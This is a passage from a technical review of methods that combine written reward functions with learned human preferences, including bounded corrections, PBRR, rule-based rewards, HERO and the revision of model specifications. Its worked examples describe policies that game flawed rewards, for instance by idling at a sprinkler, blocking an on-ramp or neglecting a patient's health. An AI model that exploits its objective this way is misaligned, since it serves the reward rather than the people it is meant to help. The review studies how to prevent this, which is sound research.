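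The base also reduced the number of comparisons needed. When the researchers cut the usual 5,000 comparisons over a full run to as few as 500, the success rate of PEBBLE, a standard method that learns only from comparisons, fell below 60%. With the distance formula or the GPT-5 formula as a base, the success rate stayed at or above 85%.

In a test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons, the base again led to faster learning and higher success. This is weaker evidence about human judgement, because the volunteers could see each clip's total reward.

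The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical arm. When the task was to pick up a block and take it to a target, PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 800,000 training steps. With a base that measured only the distance from hand to block, the arm succeeded 85% of the time after 600,000 steps and 95% after 800,000.

These results are good evidence for starting from a written base, but they provide little evidence about the bound. PEBBLE's reward network also ends in a tanh, so the comparison with it mainly tests the addition of r0. Cao and colleagues don't report comparing the tanh limit with a squared penalty or with no limit.

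The bound was also too loose to filter out wrong labels. Each clip lasts 50 steps, so corrections of up to 1 per step in either direction can change the gap between two clips by up to 100. At a gap of only 10, the Bradley–Terry model assigns a 99.995% probability to the higher-scoring clip being preferred. The network could therefore fit almost any label, right or wrong, without reaching the bound. The guarantee on probability ratios doesn't apply either, because the method has no KL penalty toward a reference policy.

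### A base with the wrong sign

One result seems to show that a bounded correction can overcome any error in r0. The researchers reversed the sign of the distance formula, so it rewarded the robot for keeping away from the object and for keeping the object away from its target. A robot trained on the reversed formula alone could not learn the task, but with corrections it reached 100% success.

The original abstract listed a negated base among the bases that improved performance. The revised paper makes a weaker claim and reports that on the door-unlocking task, the robot learned more slowly with this base than with PEBBLE.

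Cao and colleagues explain that the network learns to associate low values of the base with preferred behaviour. That can work only if the bound allows a correction large enough to reverse the base. It probably did here, since the distances in these tasks range from roughly 0.01 to 1 and the correction can vary by 2, but they did not test a larger reversed base.

Suppose the reversed base rises from 0 at the target to 0.5 far away. If the correction falls from 1 to −1 over the same range, the total falls from 1 to −0.5, and the robot learns to approach. If the base instead rose from 0 to 5, with the same correction, the total would rise from 1 to 4, and the robot would still stay away.

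The researchers warn that the correction could not fix a base with a much larger spread, so they divide the base, r0, by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. None of their bases had a large enough spread for this to change the results, so they never tested the case they warn about. The division may not be enough, because values spread evenly with a standard deviation of 1 cover a range of about 3.5, which is more than a correction between −1 and 1 can reverse. The correction method also fails on some reward-hacking tasks.

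In a less extreme case, GPT-5's formula for a simulated walker gave half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height. The correction had to cancel part of that reward before it could encourage walking, and the walker learned more slowly than with a base formula that only penalised leaning.

### Bounding the written part as well

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) clips the written reward and the learned reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds them, so each can contribute at most 1 to the gap between two states. The learned reward can cancel even the largest written gap and can reverse any smaller one. This prevents the written reward, r0, from being too large to correct, but clipping also discards information, since written rewards of 0.6 and 6, for example, both become 0.5.

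A language model writes the formula, and a model that interprets video supplies the comparisons. When checked against actual task progress, the video model chose correctly in 51.5% of comparisons, chose wrongly in 15.0%, and gave no preference in the rest. The robots still averaged a 99.0% success rate across seven tasks, compared with 99.3% using the benchmark's own detailed reward.

Alone, the written part averaged 83% and the learned part 59%, both lower than the two combined. On a version of Button-press, the written part reached 59.3% alone and the learned part 8.7%, but together they reached 100%. On three other tasks, with cloth, rope and water, the learned part did better than the written one, perhaps because it is harder to write a formula for materials that change shape.

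However, CoRe's written part changes during training, so it isn't a fixed anchor. The language model repeatedly rewrites the formula, and the system keeps the version that best predicts the comparisons. Four rounds of rewriting raised the average success of the written part alone from 53% to 83%. But the same labels shape both parts, so if the video model consistently rates the wrong behaviour as better, the formula can learn that error too. The results, from three runs per task, support combining formulas with learned rewards, but they don't show how well a fixed r0 would protect against bad labels.

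### Bounded rewards for language models

A bound can also partly replace a KL penalty. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small language model on a learned reward with no hand-specified objective. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the answers, as judged by a larger model. Capping the reward at a lower value had a similar effect.

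The type of bound mattered a lot. In the best method, the reward for an answer was σ(r − rref), where r is the answer's learned reward and rref is that of a reference answer. The bounded reward rises quickly for small improvements and then levels off. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length.

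| Treatment of the learned reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Squared penalty when training the reward model | 0.0% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits moved. As the policy found higher-scoring outputs, the running average rose and raised the ceiling. That can't be the whole explanation, since the method that used a running minimum and maximum also had moving limits and did well.

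Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounded rewards to more stable training. Their algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make that prediction harder. They prove that if every step's reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0.99, this still allows a standard deviation of 100, so in long tasks bounding each step's reward again bounds the total only loosely.

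Even the best method gives little protection against rare outputs. A reward between 0 and 1 is equivalent to a correction with c = 0.5, because adding a constant doesn't change the KL optimum. With β = 0.1, an output could still become 22,000 times as likely. The method probably helps because it removes most of the incentive to raise scores that are already high.

### The three anchors compared

The table describes each anchor on its own unless it lists a combination. Its entries apply when the designer adds the squared penalty to the summed preference loss, not the average.

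| | Squared penalty on δ | Bounded correction | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restrains | The size of the correction, with a pull that grows with distance from r0 | The size of the correction, but only near the limit | The policy's average departure from the reference policy |
| Response to more data | Gradually gives way | The limit stays the same | The penalty stays the same |
| Worst-case protection | None, since enough votes can justify any correction | Average r0 stays within 2c of the best achievable. With a KL penalty on δ as well, no output becomes more than exp(2c/β) times as likely | Weak for rare outputs, and none if extreme rewards are common enough |
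| Large specification error | Corrects it slowly, but almost fully with enough accurate comparisons | Leaves a permanent error if the needed correction exceeds c | Keeps the reference policy's behaviour, which may or may not share the error |
| Tuning needed | τ, from the typical size of errors in r0 | c, relative to the spread of r0 and, with a KL penalty, to β | β, relative to the scale of the reward, and the choice of reference policy |

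## What happens when the written objective is badly wrong?

Even a badly wrong written objective can be a useful starting point, as long as people compare behaviour where its errors matter. In four simulated tasks where training on r0 alone led to poor behaviour, a correction that mainly lowered the reward of rejected behaviour generally needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A bounded correction did worse, and in one task the researchers traced its failure to r0, which kept the system collecting comparisons in a small region around r0's mistake. Shrinkage theory doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that the anchor doesn't affect which data are collected.

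### Four flawed rewards

The evidence comes from Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, which selectively pulls the correction δ toward zero. They tested it on four tasks, including the traffic task. Each task has a true reward, which the researchers used to simulate the labeller, measure the results and do some of the preparation.

| Task | Error in r0 | What a policy trained on r0 does |
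|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: set the level of lockdown during a COVID-19 outbreak | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Insulin: choose doses for a simulated patient with diabetes | Gives priority to the cost of treatment over the patient's health | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Traffic: steer autonomous cars where an on-ramp joins a highway | Rewards mean speed instead of short commutes | Blocks the on-ramp |
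| Gridworld: water nine tomato plants on a small grid | Also rewards visiting a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

PBRR also needs a reference policy. For the first three tasks, these policies imitate real governments' decisions, a simple automatic insulin controller and a model of human driving. The researchers trained the gridworld's reference policy on the true reward, but on a grid with only a few of the tomatoes, so it waters only three of the nine.

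The method works in rounds, with δ starting at zero. Each round trains a policy on r0 + δ and records complete runs of the task (trajectories) from both this policy and the reference policy. A simulated labeller then compares each trajectory from one policy with each trajectory from the other, choosing the preferred one at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the true reward. The method then refits δ to all the comparisons so far.

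In the gridworld and traffic tasks, 19 trajectories from each policy give 19 × 19 = 361 comparisons per round. The insulin task uses 1,521 comparisons per round and the pandemic task 6,241. These counts overstate the independent evidence, since the 361 comparisons involve only 38 trajectories.

### Penalties that depend on who agrees

PBRR fits δ by minimising a loss with three terms:

preference loss
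\+ λ × average of [δ(preferred)² + δ(rejected)²] over the pairs that r0 ranks as the labeller did
\+ λ × average of δ(preferred)² over the other pairs

where λ = 10 / (number of pairs that r0 ranks as the labeller did)

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps the correction near zero where r0 already agrees with the labeller, which assumes that a correct ranking means correct rewards. But r0 can rank a pair correctly with a reward gap ten times too large, and the second term then makes the gap harder to correct.

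The third term applies when r0 conflicts with the labeller's preference. It penalises only changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the fit mostly lowers the rejected one's reward.

In both penalties, δ is the total correction over a trajectory, so the network can raise the reward of some steps and lower that of others without penalty if the changes sum to zero.

The penalties' weight λ falls as agreeing pairs accumulate, while the preference loss grows because it is summed over comparisons. This anchor therefore fades faster than a normal prior of fixed width. If comparisons and agreeing pairs both increase tenfold, the penalties' weight relative to the preference loss falls a hundredfold, while the prior's falls tenfold.

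The penalties weaken only as the labeller agrees with r0 on more pairs. λ is 2.5 if they agree on 4 of the first 361 pairs, and it falls to 0.03 once they have agreed on 300. The pull toward r0 is thus strongest when the labeller contradicts r0 most, the opposite of what happens with a heavy-tailed prior. This pull mainly determines the direction of the correction. It doesn't stop the correction, because lowering a rejected trajectory's reward still isn't penalised.

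### Why the direction matters

Comparisons determine only the difference between two trajectories' rewards, so raising one reward by 4 fits a comparison as well as lowering the other by 4. But the two corrections lead the optimiser to different behaviour in the next round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example of this, and the numbers in the table are added for illustration. The labeller has compared only the first two behaviours and preferred the reference.

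| Behaviour | r0 | Correction split evenly | Rejected behaviour lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that r0 favours | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reference policy's behaviour | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Untried behaviour, truly better than both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An ordinary squared penalty would split the correction evenly, so the reference behaviour would have the highest reward and the system would copy it. If the correction lowers only the exploit's reward, the untried behaviour has the highest reward and the system finds it after a single comparison. In the paper's version with n possible actions, a method that compares random pairs needs n/2 comparisons on average to do the same, or 500 when there are 1,000 actions.

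This works best when r0 is optimistic, meaning it never rates anything below its true reward. The behaviour with the highest reward is then either as good as r0 implies or overrated, and comparisons can reveal which. Carey's guarantee for quantilizers uses the same condition.

If r0 underrates a good behaviour, the method can stop too early. Suppose there is a fourth behaviour that is better than all the others, but r0 gives it a reward of only 1. In the second round, the labeller compares the untried behaviour with the reference and prefers it. r0 ranks this pair the same way, so the penalties discourage any further change. The untried behaviour stays ranked highest, and the fourth is never tried. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, in which the final policy beats the reference policy but falls short of the best one.

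In the experiments, PBRR worked with several rewards that were not optimistic. One gridworld reward penalised three of the nine tomatoes, and PBRR still came close to the best possible result, although it needed more comparisons. It also took only a single round to repair a traffic reward that was missing its speed term. The insulin reward in the main experiment isn't optimistic either, because it penalises the cost of good treatment.

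The written reward had to contain some information. When the researchers replaced it with a randomly initialised neural network in the gridworld, PBRR never came close to the best result. They recommend learning from scratch if no informative written reward is available.

### Other anchors on the same tasks

The researchers compared PBRR with five alternatives. Two learn a reward from scratch, and two learn a correction to r0. The fifth keeps r0 unchanged and only penalises the policy for departing from the reference policy.

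| Method | Uses r0 | Penalises leaving the reference policy | Trajectories compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty alone | Yes | Yes | None |
| Learning from scratch | No | No | The most uncertain pairs from the current and reference policies |
| Learning from scratch plus divergence penalty | No | Yes | Current policy against reference policy |
| Bounded correction | Yes | No | The most uncertain pairs from the current policy |
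| Correction plus divergence penalty | Yes | Yes | Current policy against reference policy |
| PBRR | Yes | No | Current policy against reference policy |

The bounded correction is Cao and colleagues' method, with a tanh on the network's output. The divergence penalties, from Laidlaw and colleagues, restrict how often the policy reaches each situation. For each task, the researchers picked the penalty type and strength that gave the highest true reward, an advantage no designer would have.

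Results are scaled so that 0 is the reference policy's true reward and 1 is that of a policy trained on the true reward. With three random seeds per method, PBRR did clearly better than every alternative after two rounds in every task but traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. It also did better than the reference policy in every task, whereas the alternatives often oscillated or got worse as comparisons accumulated. A designer who can't observe the true reward wouldn't know when to stop a method that behaves this way.

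Three seeds are few, so the researchers later ran six more for every method except the divergence penalty alone. They dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results, averaged the middle five and calculated 95% confidence intervals. PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every task except traffic. This is a lenient test because each task has several rounds in which PBRR could pass it. But no alternative was significantly better than PBRR in any round after comparisons began, and none had a higher average from the second round onward.

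The divergence penalty alone gave a weak result because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a mediocre reference policy, while a weak one lets it exploit r0. In two of the alternatives, the researchers also tried replacing the reference policy with the latest policy after each round, but this made little difference.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the bound, because PBRR differs from the bounded correction in both its loss and its choice of comparisons. Both differences mattered. With the ordinary preference loss, PBRR was less stable and earned less true reward in all four tasks. Even with PBRR's loss, the two other correction methods needed more comparisons than PBRR in every task except traffic. Removing just one of the loss's two penalties did harm only in the pandemic task, where the penalty on agreeing pairs mattered more, and in the insulin task, where the other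 penalty did.

### Stuck near the sprinkler

The gridworld is simple enough to show why the bounded correction failed. The first policy, trained on r0 alone, heads for the sprinkler and stays there. Three tomatoes lie on the way, and some trajectories water more of them than others. The method compares these trajectories only with each other, and the labeller always prefers the ones that water more tomatoes.

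The correction therefore raises the reward around those three tomatoes. The next policy visits the same area and produces similar trajectories, which receive similar comparisons. It never reaches the tomatoes in the top half of the grid, so no comparison can show that watering them is better. More rounds don't help because they only add evidence about the same small area.

This explanation holds whatever the size of the bound, because even an unlimited correction would have been learned without data about the top half of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that Cao and colleagues got good results on robot tasks because their written rewards at least led the robot toward the goal.

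Comparing against the reference policy solves only part of the problem. When PBRR used the ordinary preference loss, the correction raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did, as the even split did in the earlier example. The system then visited the reference policy's three tomatoes and ignored the right-hand side of the grid.

Learning from scratch failed in the gridworld for another reason. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was positive whenever the agent stood on a tomato, so the agent stayed on one. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. Although r0 was wrong about the sprinkler, the other methods could rely on it for the rest of the task instead of learning that from comparisons.

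### When the anchor steers the data

The formulas in the earlier sections treat the number of comparisons for each pair of behaviours as given. But if r0 keeps the policy away from one behaviour in a pair, that number stays at zero and the shrinkage factor stays at 1, even if people make a million comparisons of other pairs. The anchor then locks in r0's ranking of the two behaviours, when it should give way to evidence.

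Collecting comparisons on the policy's own behaviour tends to correct the rewards that r0 sets too high but not those it sets too low. If r0 overrates a behaviour, the policy seeks it out, people see it and their comparisons lower its reward. If r0 underrates a behaviour, the policy avoids it, so people don't get the chance to correct the mistake.

The strength of a KL penalty also affects which data the designer collects. Suppose r0 scores X 1 point below Y, the reference policy produces each half the time, and r0's gap carries as much weight as 16 comparisons. Halving the shrinkage factor then takes 16 comparisons that include X. A policy trained on r0 with β = 0.5 produces X 12% of the time, so the designer needs about 130 outputs. With β = 0.1, it produces X about once in 22,000 times, so the designer needs about 350,000. A weaker penalty lets the policy optimize the current objective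 harder, but the designer then takes longer to discover anything that r0 underrates.

Held-out comparisons don't reveal the problem if they come from the same policy. A designer who tunes τ or c on them would conclude that r0 is accurate, because the comparisons contain no examples of the behaviour that r0 discourages.

The remedy is to collect some comparisons from a source that r0 doesn't control. In PBRR, that source is the reference policy, which doesn't have to be a good one. When the researchers replaced it with a randomly initialised policy, PBRR's performance hardly changed. They conclude that the reference policy's usefulness depends on how much it does that the current policy doesn't. A KL penalty toward a random policy, by contrast, would pull the system toward random behaviour. Collecting comparisons from a random policy is safe only in simulation, since random doses of insulin,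 for example, could harm real patients.

More variety isn't always better, though. PBRR became less stable and learned more slowly when half of each batch compared the current policy's trajectories with each other, although this version eventually did better in the pandemic task.

### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee, each for a different version of the method.

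One theorem shows that cumulative regret, here the total true reward lost over T rounds by not using the best policy, grows roughly in proportion to √T. Four times as many rounds only double the total loss, so the average loss per round halves.

The proof assumes that a trajectory's true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires a form of exploration that the main experiments leave out. The algorithm keeps a list of all policies that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. For each pair on the list, it calculates how uncertain their difference in reward still is. It compares the current policy with the reference policy only if both are on the list and their difference is nearly as uncertain as the most uncertain pair's. Otherwise, it compares the most uncertain pair. This would prevent the gridworld failure,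 because a policy that waters the neglected tomatoes would stay on the list until people had compared it with something.

Calculating this list isn't feasible with neural networks, but the researchers tested the full algorithm on three tiny random problems with 729 possible policies each. Over 50,000 rounds, the loss grew more slowly than √T, as the theorem predicts. But they had to set the margin for ruling out policies far below the theorem's value for the algorithm to rule out any in a feasible number of rounds. They also fitted the correction with the ordinary preference loss, so this test provides no evidence about the selective penalties.

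The other guarantee, which covers the version without extra exploration, is that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy. It assumes that the penalties fade to zero, that people compare every trajectory the two policies can produce, and that the corrected reward ranks every pair as people do. The labels must be free of noise and reflect how far each trajectory's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The policy must also have stopped changing between rounds.

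The proof is short. Since the policy hasn't changed, the last round compared it with the reference policy. The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, r0 + δ, so each of its decisions is optimal under that reward, and none of its trajectories ranks below one from the reference policy. The corrected reward ranks every pair as the labels do, and the labels are correct by assumption, so none of the policy's trajectories ranks below one from the reference policy under the true reward either.

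This guarantee is only as good as the reference policy. With a random reference policy, it ensures only that the system will do at least as well as acting at random. It also allows for the early stop described above.

### Training for longer

A repaired reward may still contain errors that a policy hasn't yet exploited. To check, the researchers trained new policies from different random seeds on the final rewards from the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. The new policies reached nearly the best possible results. When training continued well past its usual length, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task.

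The insulin reward probably still overrated some behaviour that no comparison had covered because the shorter training runs never reached it. PBRR doesn't penalise changes in the policy, so only the shorter training kept the system away from this behaviour. A designer who uses a repaired reward with a stronger optimiser should therefore keep collecting comparisons or add an anchor on behaviour.

The starting point of training can also act as an anchor. In the main experiments on these three tasks, the researchers started each policy from the reference policy. In the gridworld, they started from random weights because policies started from the reference policy did not exploit r0. Limited training from a sensible policy can therefore hide a bad objective until someone trains for longer or starts from a different policy.

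### What simulated labels leave untested

The simulated labeller makes random mistakes but has no systematic bias. In the earlier notation, the shared error ω is zero, so any consistent disagreement with r0 reflects an error in r0. Human labellers might consistently reject a good behaviour, and PBRR would then lower that behaviour's reward. When labellers share an error, r0 should keep a permanent weight, but it would not because the penalties fade as agreeing pairs accumulate.

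The researchers tested additional random noise in the gridworld labels. A slight increase made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise parameter. At that level, a pair that the labeller had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. A wrong label can do particular harm in PBRR if it turns an agreeing pair into a disagreeing one, because the loss then allows the fit to lower the better trajectory's reward without penalty.

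People may also judge behaviour by a different standard. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, discuss doubts that people choose between short clips by adding up the reward in each. In an alternative model, people judge how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best ones available. For example, a car that brakes for no reason on an open road may still travel faster, and collect more reward, than a car in a traffic jam that is driven as well as the traffic allows, but a person judging the driving would prefer the second.

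The experiments reduce this problem by comparing whole trajectories, where the two standards agree more closely, but these comparisons don't show which of several hundred steps made one trajectory better. In the insulin task, the researchers had to cut each trajectory into three segments of 1,920 steps to save memory. The simulated labeller also gives each step 1% less weight than the one before, so the first 460 steps of a segment carry 99% of the weight. A doctor comparing two treatment records would be unlikely to give so little weight to the last three quarters of each.

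The amount of labelling is another obstacle. Two rounds of the pandemic task require 12,482 comparisons, more than the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, and each comparison involves two complete pandemics of 192 steps. People could probably rank the trajectories with far fewer comparisons, but nobody has shown that PBRR would work as well with fewer.

The researchers also chose learning rates and network sizes using trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. This helped the alternatives as well as PBRR, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair. But a designer with only r0 and labellers might get worse results from any of these methods.

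Designers could try to change how people answer instead of changing the model of their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) uses studies with human participants to test whether this is possible. If people's answers fit the assumed model better, the learned correction could be more accurate, but labellers who follow the model perfectly can still share a mistaken view of which behaviour is better.

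## How are written rules and learned preferences combined in language models?

Developers of language models write the base objective as checks, a list of rules or a long document, and combine it with learned rewards in different ways. If they add a score for following the rules to a learned reward, a high enough learned reward can outweigh the rules. If they use the learned reward only to rank answers for which a check gives the same result, the learned reward can never override the check, even when the check is wrong. Developers revise the longer documents using human judgement rather than a formula, and tests of OpenAI's document have found contradictions and gaps.

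### Adding rule scores to a learned reward

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI published an early combination of written rules and learned preferences in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted a chatbot that would politely refuse certain requests without also refusing harmless ones, and they started from a reward model that had learned only which answers people find helpful.

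They broke their written policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, and others calculated from them, are the features φ1 to φN. The total reward is

learned reward + w1φ1 + w2φ2 + … + wNφN

To choose the weights w, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and ranked them by the rules. They then minimised the average, over pairs of answers, of

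max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

This loss falls to zero once the better answer leads by 1, so the fit gains nothing from a larger lead.

Suppose a user asks for something forbidden. The learned reward is 3 for a harmful answer and 1 for a polite refusal, and the fitted rules add 3 to the refusal and nothing to the harmful answer. The refusal leads 4 to 3, so the loss is zero. If reinforcement learning then finds a harmful answer with a learned reward of 5, it wins 5 to 4. The rule score stays within a fixed range once the weights are set, because the features are probabilities, but the formula puts no limit on the learned reward. A bounded correction instead limits the learned part.

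The weights also don't depend on how accurate the rules are. The fitting process treats the rules' ranking as correct and gives the rules enough weight to override the learned preferences on the sample answers, whether or not people would agree with that ranking.

The table compares three chatbots. Members of the research team judged the answers for the first two columns. For the third, an automatic grader judged answers to unsafe requests from WildChat, a public set of conversations.

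| Reward | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | No forbidden content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule score added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns by taking their harmonic mean. The rule score does best, at 97.1, compared with 95.8 for helpfulness only and 91.7 for human labels. But its lead over helpfulness only is little more than one standard error, and the combined score weights a needless refusal as heavily as a harmful answer. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harm would choose the human labels.

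The human labels had two weaknesses that more of the same data would not have fixed. First, the comparisons included too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests. The first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, so the researchers had to repair the data. Second, for requests about self-harm, some labellers mistakenly favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries.

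These results show that the rule score made the chatbot follow the written policy. Because the judges applied the same policy, the results don't show whether the policy was right. The score also depends on the model that grades the statements. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

### Letting a checker overrule the learned reward

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, designed a reward in which the written side always wins. Their method, HERO, trains language models on maths problems. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and passes or fails it, and a learned reward model scores every answer as well. For each problem, HERO rescales the learned scores separately among the answers that passed and the answers that failed:

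reward if passed = 1 − β + 2β × position

reward if failed = −α + 2α × position

Here, position is (score − lowest score in the group) / (highest score − lowest score), which is 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest. Passed answers get between 1 − β and 1 + β, and failed answers get between −α and α. The table shows the results for four answers to one problem. The "simple sum" column is the learned score plus 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

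| Answer | Checker | Learned score | Simple sum | HERO, α = β = 0.1 | HERO, α = β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 6 | 7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| B | Pass | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C | Fail | 9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | Fail | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the simple sum, the failed answer C has the highest reward. With α and β at 0.1, C would rank below both passed answers even with a learned score of a million. Failed answers always rank below passed ones when α + β is less than 1. If both are 0.6, C ranks above B. HERO also gives more weight to problems whose learned scores vary more, but this doesn't change the order of the answers to a problem, because they all share the same weight.

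HERO is thus a bounded correction, limited to less than half the gap between a pass and a fail. But unlike a tanh, its rescaling stretches small differences. If only two answers fail and their learned scores are 1.00 and 1.01, their rescaled scores are −α and α, so noise in the reward model can have as much effect as a real difference in quality.

The guarantee depends on the checker's accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to compare automatically, for instance because the same answer can take several forms. The best rule-based checker never passed a wrong answer but failed 32% of the correct ones. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. Under HERO, a correct answer that the checker fails can never earn more than α, however highly the reward model scores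 it, so the reward model cannot undo the checker's mistake.

The learned score is most useful when every answer to a problem fails. The training algorithm learns from differences among answers to the same problem, so a checker that fails them all provides no signal. The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model after training on 2,000 problems. An automatic checker graded the easily checked tests, and a language model graded the others.

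| Reward used in training | Trained on easily checked problems: easily checked tests | Same training: hard-to-check tests | Trained on hard-to-check problems: easily checked tests | Same training: hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score only | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Training on the checker alone worked better than training on the learned score alone when the training problems suited the checker. When they didn't, it left the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests than before reinforcement learning (48.2%). HERO had the highest average in every column. With a weaker starting model, its averages were 2 to 6 points above the better of the two alternatives, but on one benchmark it scored 28.4% and the checker scored 31.6%.

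The best range for the learned score also depended on the checker. Tao and colleagues found that α = 0.05 worked best on problems the checker handles well, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on a mixture where it fails many answers. Shrinkage theory would suggest this, since written rules should constrain the learned score less where they make more mistakes. But even with the larger values, the learned score could only separate answers that had received the same verdict from the checker, not correct a wrong verdict.

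### Rules with different levels of authority

A checker works for maths, but most chatbot requests have no known solution to compare with. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and assigns each instruction a level of authority. Root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, and neither developers nor users can override them. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Below them come system rules, which only OpenAI can set, and then developer-level and user-level instructions. Context alone can override the guidelines at the bottom. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

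The levels determine who can override a rule in a conversation. A single request can set aside a guideline, but no number of requests can override a root-level rule. Although this resembles anchoring some parts of an objective more tightly than others, the levels don't determine how much evidence would justify rewriting a rule.

Revising the Model Spec is a separate process. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the usual reasons for a change: public feedback, ambiguities found in testing, new policies and new products. Some rules also become unnecessary. For example, OpenAI once told its models to show their working on hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this anyway.

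When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the document, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and corrects either the behaviour or the document. This is reasonable because the conflict alone doesn't show which one is wrong. A shrinkage formula would produce a compromise between the two, whereas people at OpenAI decide which one to change.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its own document more authority over training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. If the company fully achieved this, the shrinkage factor would be 1 wherever preference data conflict with the constitution. But unlike HERO's formula, this aim doesn't restrict the learned part automatically. Somebody has to notice and change any training data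 that pull the model away from the text.

### Checking the document against public preferences

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tried to find where the Model Spec differs from what people want. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the researchers compared its rankings with the participants' rankings. The participants didn't comment on the Model Spec itself.

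People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is not a measure of the Model Spec's accuracy. Agreement might be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts where the best answer is debatable. But the model that applied the document had also learned from human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the text, so some of the agreement may come from the model rather than the document.

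The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with a language model that drafted new wording and kept the versions that best matched people's rankings. OpenAI adopted some proposals and rejected or postponed others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, lists examples of each, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same outcome for each example. OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any topic or politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also favoured allowing more political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI did not adopt this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed allowing erotica for consenting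 adults until it had done more work on safeguards, although many participants supported the change and it fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions.

OpenAI states that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy. This resembles using a smaller τ, and so a tighter anchor, for those rules. The resemblance ends when OpenAI refuses a change, as it did with tailored political content, because under a normal prior enough votes would eventually justify the change. Participants judged single answers, but OpenAI objected to what would happen if millions of people received such content. The rankings carried no information about those effects, so they had a shared error (ω in the earlier notation) that more rankings would not reduce.

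A developer who revises a document to fit people's rankings needs new rankings to test the revision and to learn further corrections, because the old rankings have already shaped the text.

### Contradictions and gaps

Even a document that reflects people's values can be hard to apply. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites earlier work showing that when principles conflict or leave something open, labellers and training algorithms have a great deal of discretion in how to apply them.

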